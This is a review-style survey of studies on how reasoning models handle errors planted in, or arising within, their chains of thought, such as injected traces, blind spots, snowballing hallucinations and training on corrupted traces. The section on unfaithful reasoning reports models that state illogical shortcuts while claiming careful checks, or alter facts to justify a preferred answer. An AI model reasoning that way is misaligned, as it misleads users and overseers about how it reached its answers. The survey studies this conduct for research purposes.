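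### A whole trace that goes wrong

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, gave models no sound reasoning to return to. They began the model's thinking with a passage from elsewhere and let the model continue. Their main models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces. The passages were of four kinds:

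- rambling that contained no information about the problem,
- an *irrelevant* trace, which solved a different question,
- a *misdirecting* trace, which solved a slightly altered version of the question,
- an *incorrect* trace, which tackled the right question and reached a wrong answer.

One question gives some values of a polynomial and asks for its value at 8. The correct answer is 3/56. The misdirecting trace was a calculation of a simpler polynomial's value at 6. The incorrect trace used the right polynomial but ended with the answer 1/9.

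Without an inserted passage, every model answered more than 70 percent of the questions correctly on average. All four kinds of passage lowered accuracy, in the worst case by 92 percent of a model's original score. Irrelevant traces, incorrect traces and complete misdirecting traces lowered it the most.

The models could often identify an unhelpful passage that they failed to recover from. When Yang and colleagues showed them an irrelevant trace and asked whether it addressed the question, the large models were almost always right, but they still followed the same kind of trace when it appeared in their own thinking. The models were bad at both identifying incorrect traces and recovering from them, so they may fail to recover from these because they don't find the mistake.

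Larger models sometimes did worse. When the researchers inserted only the first tenth of an irrelevant trace, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest, and two other model families showed a similar pattern. The researchers read 30 of the largest model's failures on this test, and in 28 the model had continued in the style of the inserted passage. Larger models may be better at continuing whatever text they have, which is a disadvantage when the text is about the wrong question.

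### Why the results differ

Von Recum and colleagues left between 10 and 90 percent of a sound trace in the context, so a model that rejected the altered step could resume its earlier reasoning. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a model could return only to the question. Von Recum and colleagues' changes did more harm early in the trace, when the model had less sound reasoning to return to, which supports this explanation.

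The errors also differed in size. A model given a single wrong step still has to work out the rest of the problem, while a complete incorrect trace usually contains a whole argument and a final answer. Some of the loss may therefore come from models copying that answer, as Garcia's small models did when a solution ended in a wrong answer line.

The two studies also selected their problems in nearly opposite ways. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model and others had solved. Yang and colleagues used a model of the same size and family to write the incorrect traces, and dropped every question that it answered correctly in all five attempts. Their questions included competition mathematics and graduate-level science, where a model is less likely to replace a bad argument with a good one.

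The two studies found similar results where their conditions were similar. In von Recum and colleagues' logic problems, adding "Wait" after an unrelated opening raised the pass rate by 20.5 points on average. Without it, the models must have failed at least that share of problems, so their recovery was far from near-perfect. Von Recum and colleagues also single out EXAONE Deep, a 32-billion-parameter model, as easily derailed by unrelated openings. It belongs to one of the model families in which Yang and colleagues found that larger models did worse.

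### A wrong result after correct steps

In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) changed only digits in the results at the end of a calculation and left the working intact. They then pasted the altered reasoning into the prompt as the model's "previous thought" and asked the question again.

In one test, researchers changed a single digit in the product of 38,697,082 and 4,133,991. DeepSeek-R1 worked through the multiplication again and reached a final sum of 159,973,350,017,180 + 38,697,082. The correct total is 159,973,388,714,262, but R1 wrote 159,973,389,714,262, which contains the planted digit.

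On word problems, R1 and two other reasoning models, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao, adopted the changed digit every time. OpenAI's o1 did so about a third of the time, and its o3-mini never did. Kimi and Doubao still adopted the digit every time when a prompt told them that their earlier thinking was wrong and to ignore it. The differences between models mean little because the test used only six problems, and R1 gave no final answer on three of them.

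The models' second traces were often shorter than their first, and their reasoning time sometimes fell by more than 60 percent. Cui and colleagues attribute this to misplaced confidence in the supplied result, which the models checked only briefly. In von Recum and colleagues' experiment, a wrong step in the middle of an argument made the traces longer. A model has to continue from an unfinished step, which may expose the error, whereas a finished result requires no further work. Cui and colleagues' models caught larger changes more often. One noticed that its total differed from the supplied one by $3,000 and kept its own.

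### What expressions of doubt contribute

Von Recum and colleagues measured doubt as the share of sentences suggesting that the earlier reasoning contained an error or something irrelevant. This share was about 15 percent in unaltered traces, and slightly higher in traces that reached the right answer. It rose sharply after most changes and returned to normal within about five sentences.

Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. When a language model reworded the trace so far, it removed much of the hedging, and doubt fell to about 7 percent. The reasoning models then continued in the same assured style, with doubt at about 8 percent. Seven of the nine models wrote traces that were 22 to 62 percent shorter, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change, including the planted errors.

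Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is an important way models recover. The paraphrasing result gives some support for this, but paraphrasing was the only change that affected the whole trace instead of one step. A grading model marked 2 to 8 percent of sampled paraphrases as not equivalent to the original, so some may have lost a necessary detail. To isolate the effect of doubt, researchers could delete the sentences that express it and leave the rest of the wording unchanged.

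A model can doubt its reasoning and still fail to recover from a planted error. In 29 of the 30 failures that Yang and colleagues read, the model re-examined its work at least once, but checked only details within the line of reasoning it was already following. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the inserted passages raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points for incorrect traces and complete misdirecting traces, but the models still reached at most about half their normal accuracy. A general instruction to find and correct mistakes, placed with the question, had almost no effect.

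### The same error in the user's message and in the model's reply

Models without this training rarely express such doubt about their own text. Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* measures how much this costs them. Let $A_{\text{user}}$ be the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer when an error is in the user's message, and $A_{\text{own}}$ the share when the same error is in the model's own reply. Tsui defines the *blind spot* as

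$$B = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}.$$

Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer to 65.2 percent of altered school mathematics problems when the error was in the user's message, but to only 1.9 percent when it was in its own reply. The model's blind spot is therefore $1 - 0.019/0.652$, or 97.1 percent. A value of zero would mean that the location of the error made no difference. The measure counts only the final answer, so it does not distinguish silent bypass from self-correction.

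Across 14 non-reasoning models, the blind spot averaged 64.5 percent. It occurs even on easy problems. On a set of questions such as which letter comes after A, Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7 percent of wrong answers when they were in the user's message, but 42.7 percent when they were in its own reply.

Adding "Wait" after the error, with no further training, cut the average blind spot by 89.3 percent. On the altered school problems, the models' average accuracy on errors in their own replies rose from 18.3 to 79.6 percent, compared with 88.1 percent for errors in the user's message. "But" and "However" raised accuracy on the models' own errors to about 60 percent. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so these results do not measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

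Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples that models learn from. In five common datasets for training assistants, the median example contained no correction words, such as "wait", "but" and "however". The median was 30 in one collection of reasoning traces and 170 in another. These counts are per example, and reasoning traces are long, so the difference per sentence is smaller.

A training experiment gives stronger evidence. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 traces from a reasoning-model collection, and the model's blind spot fell by 76.0 percent on average. More than 98 percent of the traces were not about mathematics, but the model still improved on mathematics problems, so it seems to have learned a general tendency to correct errors.

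The blind spot percentage makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it was. On the altered school problems, accuracy on errors in the model's own reply rose from 1.9 to 36.3 percent, but accuracy on errors in the user's message fell from 65.2 to 55.6 percent. Both changes reduced the blind spot, which fell to 34.7 percent. It would have been 44.3 percent if accuracy on the user's errors had stayed the same.

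Reasoning models have a small blind spot, and in some cases a negative one, meaning they do better on errors in their own text than on errors in other text. This fits Sinha and colleagues' finding of self-conditioning in models that answered without a reasoning trace. Adding the word "Wait" can provide much of the same benefit. It raised DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy on errors in its own replies from 56.7 to 90.2 percent, almost matching the 90.8 percent of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it.

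Tsui also averaged the difference in two small models' internal activity between the two placements of the error, which gave a direction that represents whose turn the text belongs to. Shifting Llama's activity towards the user's side raised its accuracy on errors in its own reply from 1.9 to 31.4 percent, while a random shift of the same size raised it to only 2.8 percent. "Wait" hardly moved the activity along this direction. Making the model treat its text as someone else's is therefore only one of at least two ways to trigger correction.

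### A proposed theory of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to derive the blind spot mathematically. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state. A matrix $J_t$ describes how a small change in the state at one step affects the state at the next, and the product of these matrices,

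$$F_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} J_t,$$

turns the initial disturbance into its effect after $T$ steps. The spectral radius $\rho$ of $F_T$, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is roughly the factor by which repeated application of the matrix stretches a disturbance. Their main theorem states that a model has a blind spot exactly when $\rho \ge 1$, so that errors do not die away.

Their reported estimates are consistent with their explanation. Two ordinary models had $\rho$ of 1.31 and 1.22 and blind spots above 60 percent, while two reasoning models had $\rho$ of 0.81 and 0.74 and blind spots below 10 percent. But the two pairs also differed in training, so the figures are consistent with Tsui's explanation too.

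The proof does not match the experiment. It treats an error in the model's own text as a disturbance in the internal state, and an error in the user's message as fixed input. In Tsui's benchmark, an experimenter typed both errors, and the same network reads both as fixed input.

The account of "Wait" has a further problem. Petrova and Vejsiu measure the relative size of the change that a word makes to the internal state, call it $\kappa$, and claim that the word triggers correction if

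$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

For $\rho \ge 1$ the right-hand side is zero or negative, so practically any word would trigger correction in every model that has a blind spot. They acknowledge that the threshold is vacuous in this range. Their calculation for "Wait", with $\kappa = 0.243$ and a threshold of 0.026, assumes $\rho = 0.95$, but under their own theorem, no blind spot exists at that value. Tsui's training experiment therefore remains the better evidence about the cause.

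### Recovery after the thinking has gone wrong

Some reasoning models recover from an error without writing any correction. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the thinking of four models. Three of the models, from the DeepSeek-R1 family, often carried the error through to the end of their thinking but then gave the right answer. In one case the thinking ended with a result of $20, but the final answer was $18, which was correct.

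This silent bypass happened in 55 to 78 percent of runs on school problems, while explicit corrections occurred in fewer than 6 percent, even though these models are known for correcting themselves in their text. By contrast, the fourth model, Qwen3-4B, recovered within its thinking in 42.7 percent of runs on school problems and 81.9 percent on harder ones. Models can therefore recover without expressing doubt in their text, and how often they do so varies by model.

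Phan and colleagues checked whether the R1 models had memorised the answers or had ignored the faulty thinking and solved the problem afresh. The pattern persisted on unpublished problems and when the researchers hid the question, leaving the model with only the faulty thinking. They also extracted a direction from the models' internal activity during these recoveries. In one model, this direction was most strongly associated with the word "Wait". Strengthening the direction made the models better at finding mistakes.

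Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that a simple classifier using a model's internal activity could rank a correct trace above a wrong one 95 percent of the time, although the model stated nearly the same confidence in both. But they could not use this signal to repair the errors. The classifier was right 79 percent of the time from the first step alone, before many of the errors could have occurred, so it may partly have been measuring how hard the question was.

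Silent recovery is much rarer when the errors are natural. Phan and colleagues found it in at most 1.9 percent of all problems, but the models had reasoned through most of the problems correctly. When the thinking ended in a wrong result, the final answer was still right in 0 to 11 percent of cases. This is close to the rate in Tsui's test, where models caught 4.3 to 10.8 percent of their own mistakes.

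Both ranges leave out errors that the models had already corrected. Phan and colleagues count a trace in which the model corrects itself as correct thinking, and Tsui chose mistakes that the models had not corrected. Tsui's choice fixes $A_{\text{own}}$ at zero, which makes the blind spot formula useless for natural errors. Tsui treats the result as a minimum estimate of the mistakes that a model could have fixed. The sample also included olympiad problems, which may have been too hard for these models. Excluding them raised the share of mistakes caught in one of the two collections from 6–10 percent to 10–13 percent.

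*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) includes the repaired errors and finds far more recovery. On competition mathematics problems, reasoning models recovered from 40.8 percent of the failures detected in their traces, compared with 17.8 percent for ordinary models. However, ordinary models recovered more often on LogiQA2, a test of logical reading.

Outside researchers cannot run most of these experiments on the strongest current models. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) had to leave out proprietary models because their providers do not let users insert text into a model's reasoning and have the model continue from there. The open models it tested date from May 2026 or earlier, and it warns that newer ones may be much better at detecting changes. Researchers can still paste an altered trace into the prompt, as Cui and colleagues did, but Tsui's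 results show that a model may treat an error there quite differently from the same error in its own text.

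## Errors that models make on their own

The models Tsui tested caught few of their own errors on a second look. Such errors may be harder to correct than planted ones because a model tends to err where it is weak, and the same weakness may lead it to miss the error when it checks.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, compared planted errors with models' own errors in three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained each model on worked solutions to multiplication problems or small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the solutions contained planted errors, such as 9,872 + 86,380 = 106,252 instead of 96,252. Each error was followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the right step. The researchers then cut off new solutions just after a wrong step and let the model continue. Some of these wrong steps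 were planted, and others came from a version of the model trained only on correct solutions.

On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94 percent of planted errors but 8 percent of natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma 3 recognised 83 percent of planted errors but 20 percent of natural ones. Qwen2.5 did best on multiplication, where it recognised 78 percent of natural errors but corrected only 40 percent. After flagging a mistake, the models often wrote the same wrong line again.

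The natural errors were of the same kind as the planted ones. When the researchers generated 10,000 planted errors for a multiplication step that a model had got wrong, the model's exact error was among them at least 95 percent of the time. The two differed in where they fell, which supports the explanation based on location, at least for small models trained by imitation.

With many natural errors, there is also no false line to notice. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) found that in 67.1 percent of a model's failed solutions, every equation was true. In one solution, the model multiplied 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, which the problem didn't call for, and then calculated everything else correctly. We can learn little about mistakes like this from experiments that plant false equations.

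### False claims that support a wrong answer

A model can also make false claims that it would reject in another setting. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, called this *hallucination snowballing*: after an early mistake, the model makes further false claims that are consistent with it. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions:

- whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime (always yes),
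- whether any US senator represented a certain state and attended a certain college (always no),
- whether a list of 12 flights contains a route between two cities (always no).

ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95 percent of the time, although finding a factor or a route takes several steps. ChatGPT answered 39.9 percent of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 16.6 percent correctly. They justified every wrong answer. For example, GPT-4 said that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9,685. When the researchers asked about such claims in a new session, ChatGPT identified 67 percent of its own false claims and GPT-4 identified 87 percent.

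These recognition rates may be somewhat too high. The researchers checked only false claims, so a model that tended to answer "no" to any such question would also have scored well. GPT-4's accuracy was far below the 50 percent expected from random guessing, which suggests that it did lean towards one answer on some kinds of question.

The false claims came after the answer, so they can't have caused it. Snowballing can carry an error into the answer only if the first mistake comes before the answer, as it can when a model reasons first. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt eliminated errors on the senator questions and cut the error rate to at most 10 percent on primes and 30 percent on flights. In one remaining failure, ChatGPT listed three flights from a city that had only two, then chose the one that didn't exist. About 95 percent of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers involved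 a claim that it could recognise as false.

### Snowballing in later models

*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) reused the three question sets on 14 models but scored only the yes/no answers, which doesn't show whether the models could recognise their false claims. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) provides more direct evidence from the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama-3 families, with their reasoning modes off. The models wrote long factual answers, and Claude checked each claim by web search.

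In Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, an unsupported claim made the next claim more likely to be unsupported, by a factor that rose with model size from 1.08 to 1.71. In the smallest model, 74 percent of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, so the factor of 1.08 implies about 80 percent after an unsupported one. The corresponding figures for the 8-billion-parameter model were 29 and 50 percent.

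Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable holds only in a narrow sense. The smallest model's ratio could not have exceeded 1.35, because its denominator was already 74 percent and its numerator could not exceed 100 percent. Larger models also made fewer unsupported claims overall. On one benchmark, the share of supported claims rose from 37 percent for the smallest Qwen3 model to 75 percent for the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. Still, the gap between the two rates grew from about 6 to 21 percentage points, so snowballing had not disappeared.

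Unsupported claims might also cluster because some topics are obscure. The effect persisted in answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, but this doesn't rule out obscurity, since one answer can move from well-known facts to obscure ones. Chakrabarti also used a stronger model to adjust the word probabilities between an unsupported claim and the next claim, which prevented 21 to 60 percent of the second unsupported claims. This doesn't establish that the first claim caused the second, because the same adjustment might also have prevented an unsupported claim after a supported one. A more direct test would replace the first claim with a true one and let the model continue.

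The study did not cover reasoning traces. Reasoning models often reconsider their claims, but *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes a case in which a model reconsidered a false claim, reinforced it, and carried it into the answer. Models also do not always defend an early answer. In an example from *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a model advised walking to a car wash 50 metres away, then reasoned that the car had to be driven there.

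### Cutting a trace and regenerating the rest

If a model's own error has already determined its final answer, the model should reach that answer again when it continues from the same partial trace. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026). They kept the first 75 percent of each trace, had the model write the rest again, and compared the new final answer with the original. The table gives the results for GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on one science benchmark and three mathematics competitions. It covers only problems on which the model's first attempts included both right and wrong answers.

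| Benchmark | Right answers repeated | Wrong answers repeated |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 66.0% | 22.3% |
| HMMT February 2026 | 87.8% | 48.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 95.5% | 61.7% |
| Brumo 2025 | 83.8% | 56.7% |

Right answers recurred more often in all 20 combinations of five models and four benchmarks, by between 7 and 60 percentage points.

The right-hand column sets an upper limit on recovery. On AIME, at least 62 percent of the wrong traces led to a wrong answer again, so at most 38 percent recovered. The column does not give propagation rates, because a continuation that reaches a different wrong answer doesn't count as a repeat, and some of the original errors may have occurred in the part that was rewritten.

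Part of the difference would probably appear even if the model started from scratch, because its wrong answers may vary from one attempt to the next. Iwase and colleagues found the same pattern on problems where fewer than half of the first attempts were right, but even on those problems the right answer can be more common than any single wrong answer.

The difference is useful for choosing among answers. In ordinary majority voting, each trace counts as one vote. In the new method, if the answers before and after regeneration match, that answer gets a weight of 1. If they differ, each gets a smaller weight, which is 1/8 in the version that favours repeated answers most.

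Suppose a question has only two possible answers. Let $\pi$ be the share of first attempts that are right, $r_C$ the rate at which right answers recur, and $r_W$ the rate at which wrong ones do. Pairs that disagree give both answers the same weight and cancel out. With enough traces, the right answer therefore wins if $\pi r_C > (1-\pi)r_W$, or

$$\pi > \frac{r_W}{r_C+r_W}.$$

With GPT-OSS-120B's rates on the science benchmark, the threshold is 22.3/(66.0 + 22.3), or 25 percent, whereas ordinary voting needs more than 50 percent.

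Real questions have more possible answers, but the method also worked on them. It came within 1 percent of the full gain from majority voting while using a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens, including those spent on regeneration. It did worse than ordinary voting for one model on AIME, where 90 percent of first attempts were right.

### Faulty steps behind right answers

An answer can be right, and recur reliably, even if the argument for it is faulty. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, asked experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics to find the first faulty step in 3,400 solutions by twelve open models. Among solutions with the right final answer, these shares contained a faulty step:

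| Problem set | Level | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School | 3.5% |
| MATH | Competition | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 51.8% |

"Faulty" here includes missing conditions and justifications. A gap in a proof is a serious flaw, but it doesn't always introduce a false value that the model must recover from, so the percentages don't measure how often errors fail to reach the final answer. Zheng and colleagues also discarded about 30 percent of solutions because the experts could not agree on them. The experts disagreed more often about faulty solutions, so the true percentages may be higher. The solvers were Qwen and Llama models from 2024 or earlier, and today's models probably make fewer mistakes on the same problems.

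*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (latest version 2026) tested six somewhat newer models on 215 problems from the Putnam university competition. It searched the solutions that reached the correct answer for a more specific fault, clearly illogical steps that the model did not acknowledge. One problem asks for which $n$ the equation $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried only one set of values for $n = 2$, wrote that it had examined the constraints carefully, and correctly concluded that only $n = 1$ works.

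When the models tried the affected problems again, 65 percent of the new solutions contained such shortcuts, so these were not random slips. Reasoning models took them about 17 percentage points less often. The strongest models also labeled these steps illogical when asked about them separately, as GPT-4 had rejected its own false factors.

The same researchers searched for silent repairs in school and competition problems and found them in 0 to 2.1 percent of correct answers from five models without reasoning training. In one such answer, GPT-4o had to find a number of bananas equal to twice 70. It wrote $y = 2 \times y$, then used the correct value of 140 without mentioning the error.

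The researchers attribute such cases to the model having memorised benchmark questions, but a model could correct a slip of notation like this one without having memorised the answer. Other cases were not really repairs. One solution contained a false statement about how far a person must stand from a dragon to be safe, but the calculation never used it.

These percentages are shares of all correct answers, most of which probably had no error to repair, so they are consistent with models often silently bypassing planted errors.

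### Reasons that follow the answer

Sometimes the answer influences the stated facts instead of the other way round. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* tested this with 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared their hemispheres and correctly answered "no". When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and again answered "no". It gave this wrong answer in 126 of 200 attempts.

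The researchers flagged a pair if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the difference matched the model's general preference for "yes" or "no". The share of flagged pairs ranged from 13.5 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on. In many of these pairs, the model stated a fact, such as a film's release date, differently in its responses to the two questions.

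The researchers think a preference for one answer shaped both the false date and the wrong answer it implied, although a reader who saw only one such trace would think the error had propagated from the date to the answer. They could partly detect these preferences in the model's internal activity before the reasoning began. The wording of a question may also affect which facts a model recalls, but that can't explain the pairs in which the model kept its facts and changed only its argument. Those made up a median of 18 percent of flagged pairs across eight models.

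### Wrong steps and wrong answers with a common cause

A faulty step and a wrong answer can have the same cause, such as a hidden preference or a hard question, without the step affecting the answer.

Suppose half of a set of questions are easy, with a 5 percent chance of a faulty step and a 5 percent chance of a wrong answer. For the other half, both chances are 50 percent. Within each half, the two are independent. Over the whole set, 46 percent of traces with a faulty step end in a wrong answer, compared with 21 percent of the others. The faulty steps seem to more than double the risk, although in this example they have no effect on the answers. Differences in difficulty could produce the same pattern in records of natural errors, including audits of agent runs, so counting how often wrong steps precede wrong answers cannot show that the steps caused them.

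The content and timing of an error provide some further evidence of whether it caused a wrong answer. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) studied models that had to decide whether the points of a network could be coloured so that no two linked points had the same colour. The models sometimes invented links. When a model wrongly declared the task impossible, the researchers checked whether the invented links would have made it so. Links that would have done so are a more plausible cause of the wrong answer than an error that merely came before it in the trace.

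A mistake in a model's reasoning is unlikely to have caused a wrong answer if the model had settled on that answer before the mistake and never changed. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) tracked which option a model favoured as it reasoned about questions with pictures. In 33.8 percent of its wrong answers, the model had settled on the wrong option by the middle of the trace and kept it to the end.

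Planting the same kind of error is a stronger test. *TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label the errors in 750 reasoning traces from grid puzzles, then planted each type in correct partial solutions. Repeating the same reasoning was among the most frequent patterns in the original traces, but planting it had no measurable effect on accuracy. Forgetting a puzzle rule appeared in only 2 to 7 percent of traces, yet planting that error cut accuracy by about 11 percentage points on two kinds of puzzle.

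## Training models on wrong reasoning steps

The experiments described so far changed the text an already trained model reads. Researchers can also change the steps a model learns from. If a model trained on wrong steps answers as well as one trained on correct steps, the steps must be useful for some reason other than being correct.

Most of these experiments use small models and formal tasks. Nobody has a mechanical test for whether pages of ordinary English form a correct derivation, and outsiders don't know which texts a commercial model learned from. For a maze or an arithmetic puzzle, a program can generate any number of problems with correct traces, corrupt those traces in a controlled way, and check every step the trained model writes.

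### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models to find a path through mazes of 30 × 30 cells. The training traces were records of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of cells it may explore next and a closed list of cells it has already explored. For each cell $n$ on the open list it calculates

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

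where $g(n)$ is the number of moves from the start and $h(n)$ is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. It closes the cell with the lowest total, adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list, and repeats until it closes the goal. Each entry in the trace records one such operation, with the cell's coordinates and its two costs. A checking program replays the operations. It rejects the trace if any of them is illegal, such as entering a wall, or if the model's final path differs from the one the search found.

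The models used the Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture with a smaller vocabulary, which reduced them to about 380 million parameters, and they started from random weights. Each model trained on 500,000 mazes. Some trained on loop-free mazes generated by Wilson's algorithm, and others on grids with randomly placed walls. For the "swapped" models, the researchers shuffled the search traces among the mazes, so each maze kept its own correct path but had a different maze's trace. Another model trained on Wilson mazes and their paths without traces.

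The table gives the percentage of test mazes solved and, in brackets, the share of correct paths that came with a valid trace. The swapped models never wrote a valid trace.

| Training mazes | Training traces | Wilson | Long corridors | Random walls | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9 (97.7) | 54.0 (92.0) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3 | 52.6 | 0.2 | 11.7 |
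| Random walls | Correct | 40.8 (89.0) | 19.9 (85.4) | 56.2 (81.1) | 62.1 (85.2) |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8 | 29.0 | 89.1 | 95.4 |

Training on traces from the wrong maze worked as well as training on correct traces for the Wilson models, and far better for the random-wall models. In a second pair of random-wall models with different starting weights, the gap on caves was smaller but still large, at 87.8 percent with wrong-maze traces and 66.3 percent with correct ones.

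Some of that gap may come from the length of the traces. A model trained on correct traces has to write every operation the search needs, and Valmeekam and colleagues report that many responses reached the 32,000-token limit without a valid solution. For the random-wall model trained on correct traces, the first error was malformed text in 31 percent of responses, compared with 4 percent for the swapped model. A swapped model can write a trace of any ordinary length because the trace is unrelated to the maze.

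Correct paths also had valid traces less often when the search was longer. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on 50,000 Wilson mazes with correct traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. The model solved 67.8 percent of new mazes in that range, and 87.9 percent of the correct paths had valid traces. It solved 16.2 percent of mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and only about half of those correct paths had valid traces.

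### School mathematics with a step checker

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on iGSM, a collection of computer-generated problems that resemble school mathematics. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts.

One problem concerns manatees. Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the intestine). Each salt marsh has three more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a marsh has manatees. The problem also mentions walruses, which are irrelevant, and asks how many organs a salt marsh has. The reference trace has five steps:

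1. Ilea per manatee: 18.
2. Manatees per marsh: 3 + 18 = 21.
3. Salivary glands per manatee: 21.
4. Organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 39, which leaves 16.
5. Organs per marsh: 21 × 16 = 336, which leaves 14.

The checker tests whether the trace defines each quantity before using it, whether each step uses the right quantities, whether the arithmetic is correct, and whether the trace ends with the quantity in the question. Writing 15 in the last step would fail the arithmetic test. Using the number of manatees in step 4 instead of the number of salivary glands would also make the trace invalid, even though both are 21 and the problem states that they are equal. A teacher would probably accept that substitution. But the checker ignores how a step combines its quantities, so a model can multiply the wrong pairs together and still pass with a wrong answer.

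The models had 124 million parameters and learned from problems with up to 15 operations (the manatee problem has five). The model trained on correct traces solved 98.8 percent of new problems with 15 operations and 58.0 percent of those with 23. The share of its correct answers that had an invalid trace rose from 0.5 percent at 15 operations to 7.5 percent at 20 and 31.6 percent at 23.

At 23 operations there were 750 correct answers with invalid traces. Puduppully and colleagues sorted them by what had gone wrong:

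| Fault in the trace | Number |
|---|---|
| The checker could not parse it, for example because of an undefined symbol | 352 |
| A step used the wrong quantity, but the value was the same | 234 |
| A step produced a wrong value, which a later step multiplied by zero | 119 |
| A wrong value reached the last step, but the answer still came out right | 20 |
| Other | 25 |

Most of these faults could not have changed the answer, so the 31.6 percent does not measure recovery from harmful errors. Zeros are unusually common in these problems, and about 15 percent of them have zero as their answer. A zero anywhere in a chain of multiplications makes the result zero, whatever the other factors are. Some of the unparsed traces resemble GPT-4o's slip with the bananas, in which the model wrote the wrong symbol but calculated with the right number.

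Trace validity also remained strong evidence of whether an answer was correct, even though many correct answers had invalid traces. By the published counts for 23 operations, 94 percent of valid traces ended in a correct answer, compared with 32 percent of invalid ones.

Puduppully and colleagues then trained models on damaged traces. In the "swapped" version, as before, they paired each problem with another problem's trace. In the shuffled versions, they jumbled the tokens of each trace's opening sentences together as a single block and left the rest intact. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

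| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The 82 percent for swapped traces is less impressive than it looks because nearly half of the problems in that column have four operations or fewer. The model trained on swapped traces solved 37 percent of problems with ten operations. Beyond the training range it scored about 17 percent, hardly more than the 15 percent it would get by always answering zero. The model trained without traces did at least as well at every level in the table, so the swapped traces did not help here.

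Shuffling the first 10 percent of sentences did not measurably reduce accuracy. The two-point advantage at 23 operations is noise, since two runs with identical training differed by ten points. None of this model's traces passed the checker, because each began with a jumbled block, but the steps after the block were well formed. In one printed example from the 30 percent version, the first readable step used the value 13 for a quantity that no readable step had defined, and the final answer was correct. The model had evidently worked out the opening steps without writing them legibly. This is plausible for a few short steps, since the model trained without traces solved 97 percent of problems with six operations. Accuracy fell more when the researchers jumbled more steps, as one would expect if the model needed the later ones.

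### Why swapped traces worked in mazes and failed in arithmetic

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two sets of unfamiliar problems were hard in different ways. The unfamiliar mazes had a new layout in a grid of the same size, whereas the harder arithmetic problems needed more operations, each depending on earlier ones. A model has to write down the intermediate results of a long chain of operations, and a trace about another problem can't contain them. This fits the arithmetic results, since models with swapped traces and models with no traces both did well on short problems and badly on long ones.

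This explanation doesn't fully account for the maze results. If the small model could have solved mazes without a relevant trace, the version trained on paths alone should have done well. It solved only 10 percent of Wilson mazes, so the irrelevant traces must have helped somehow.

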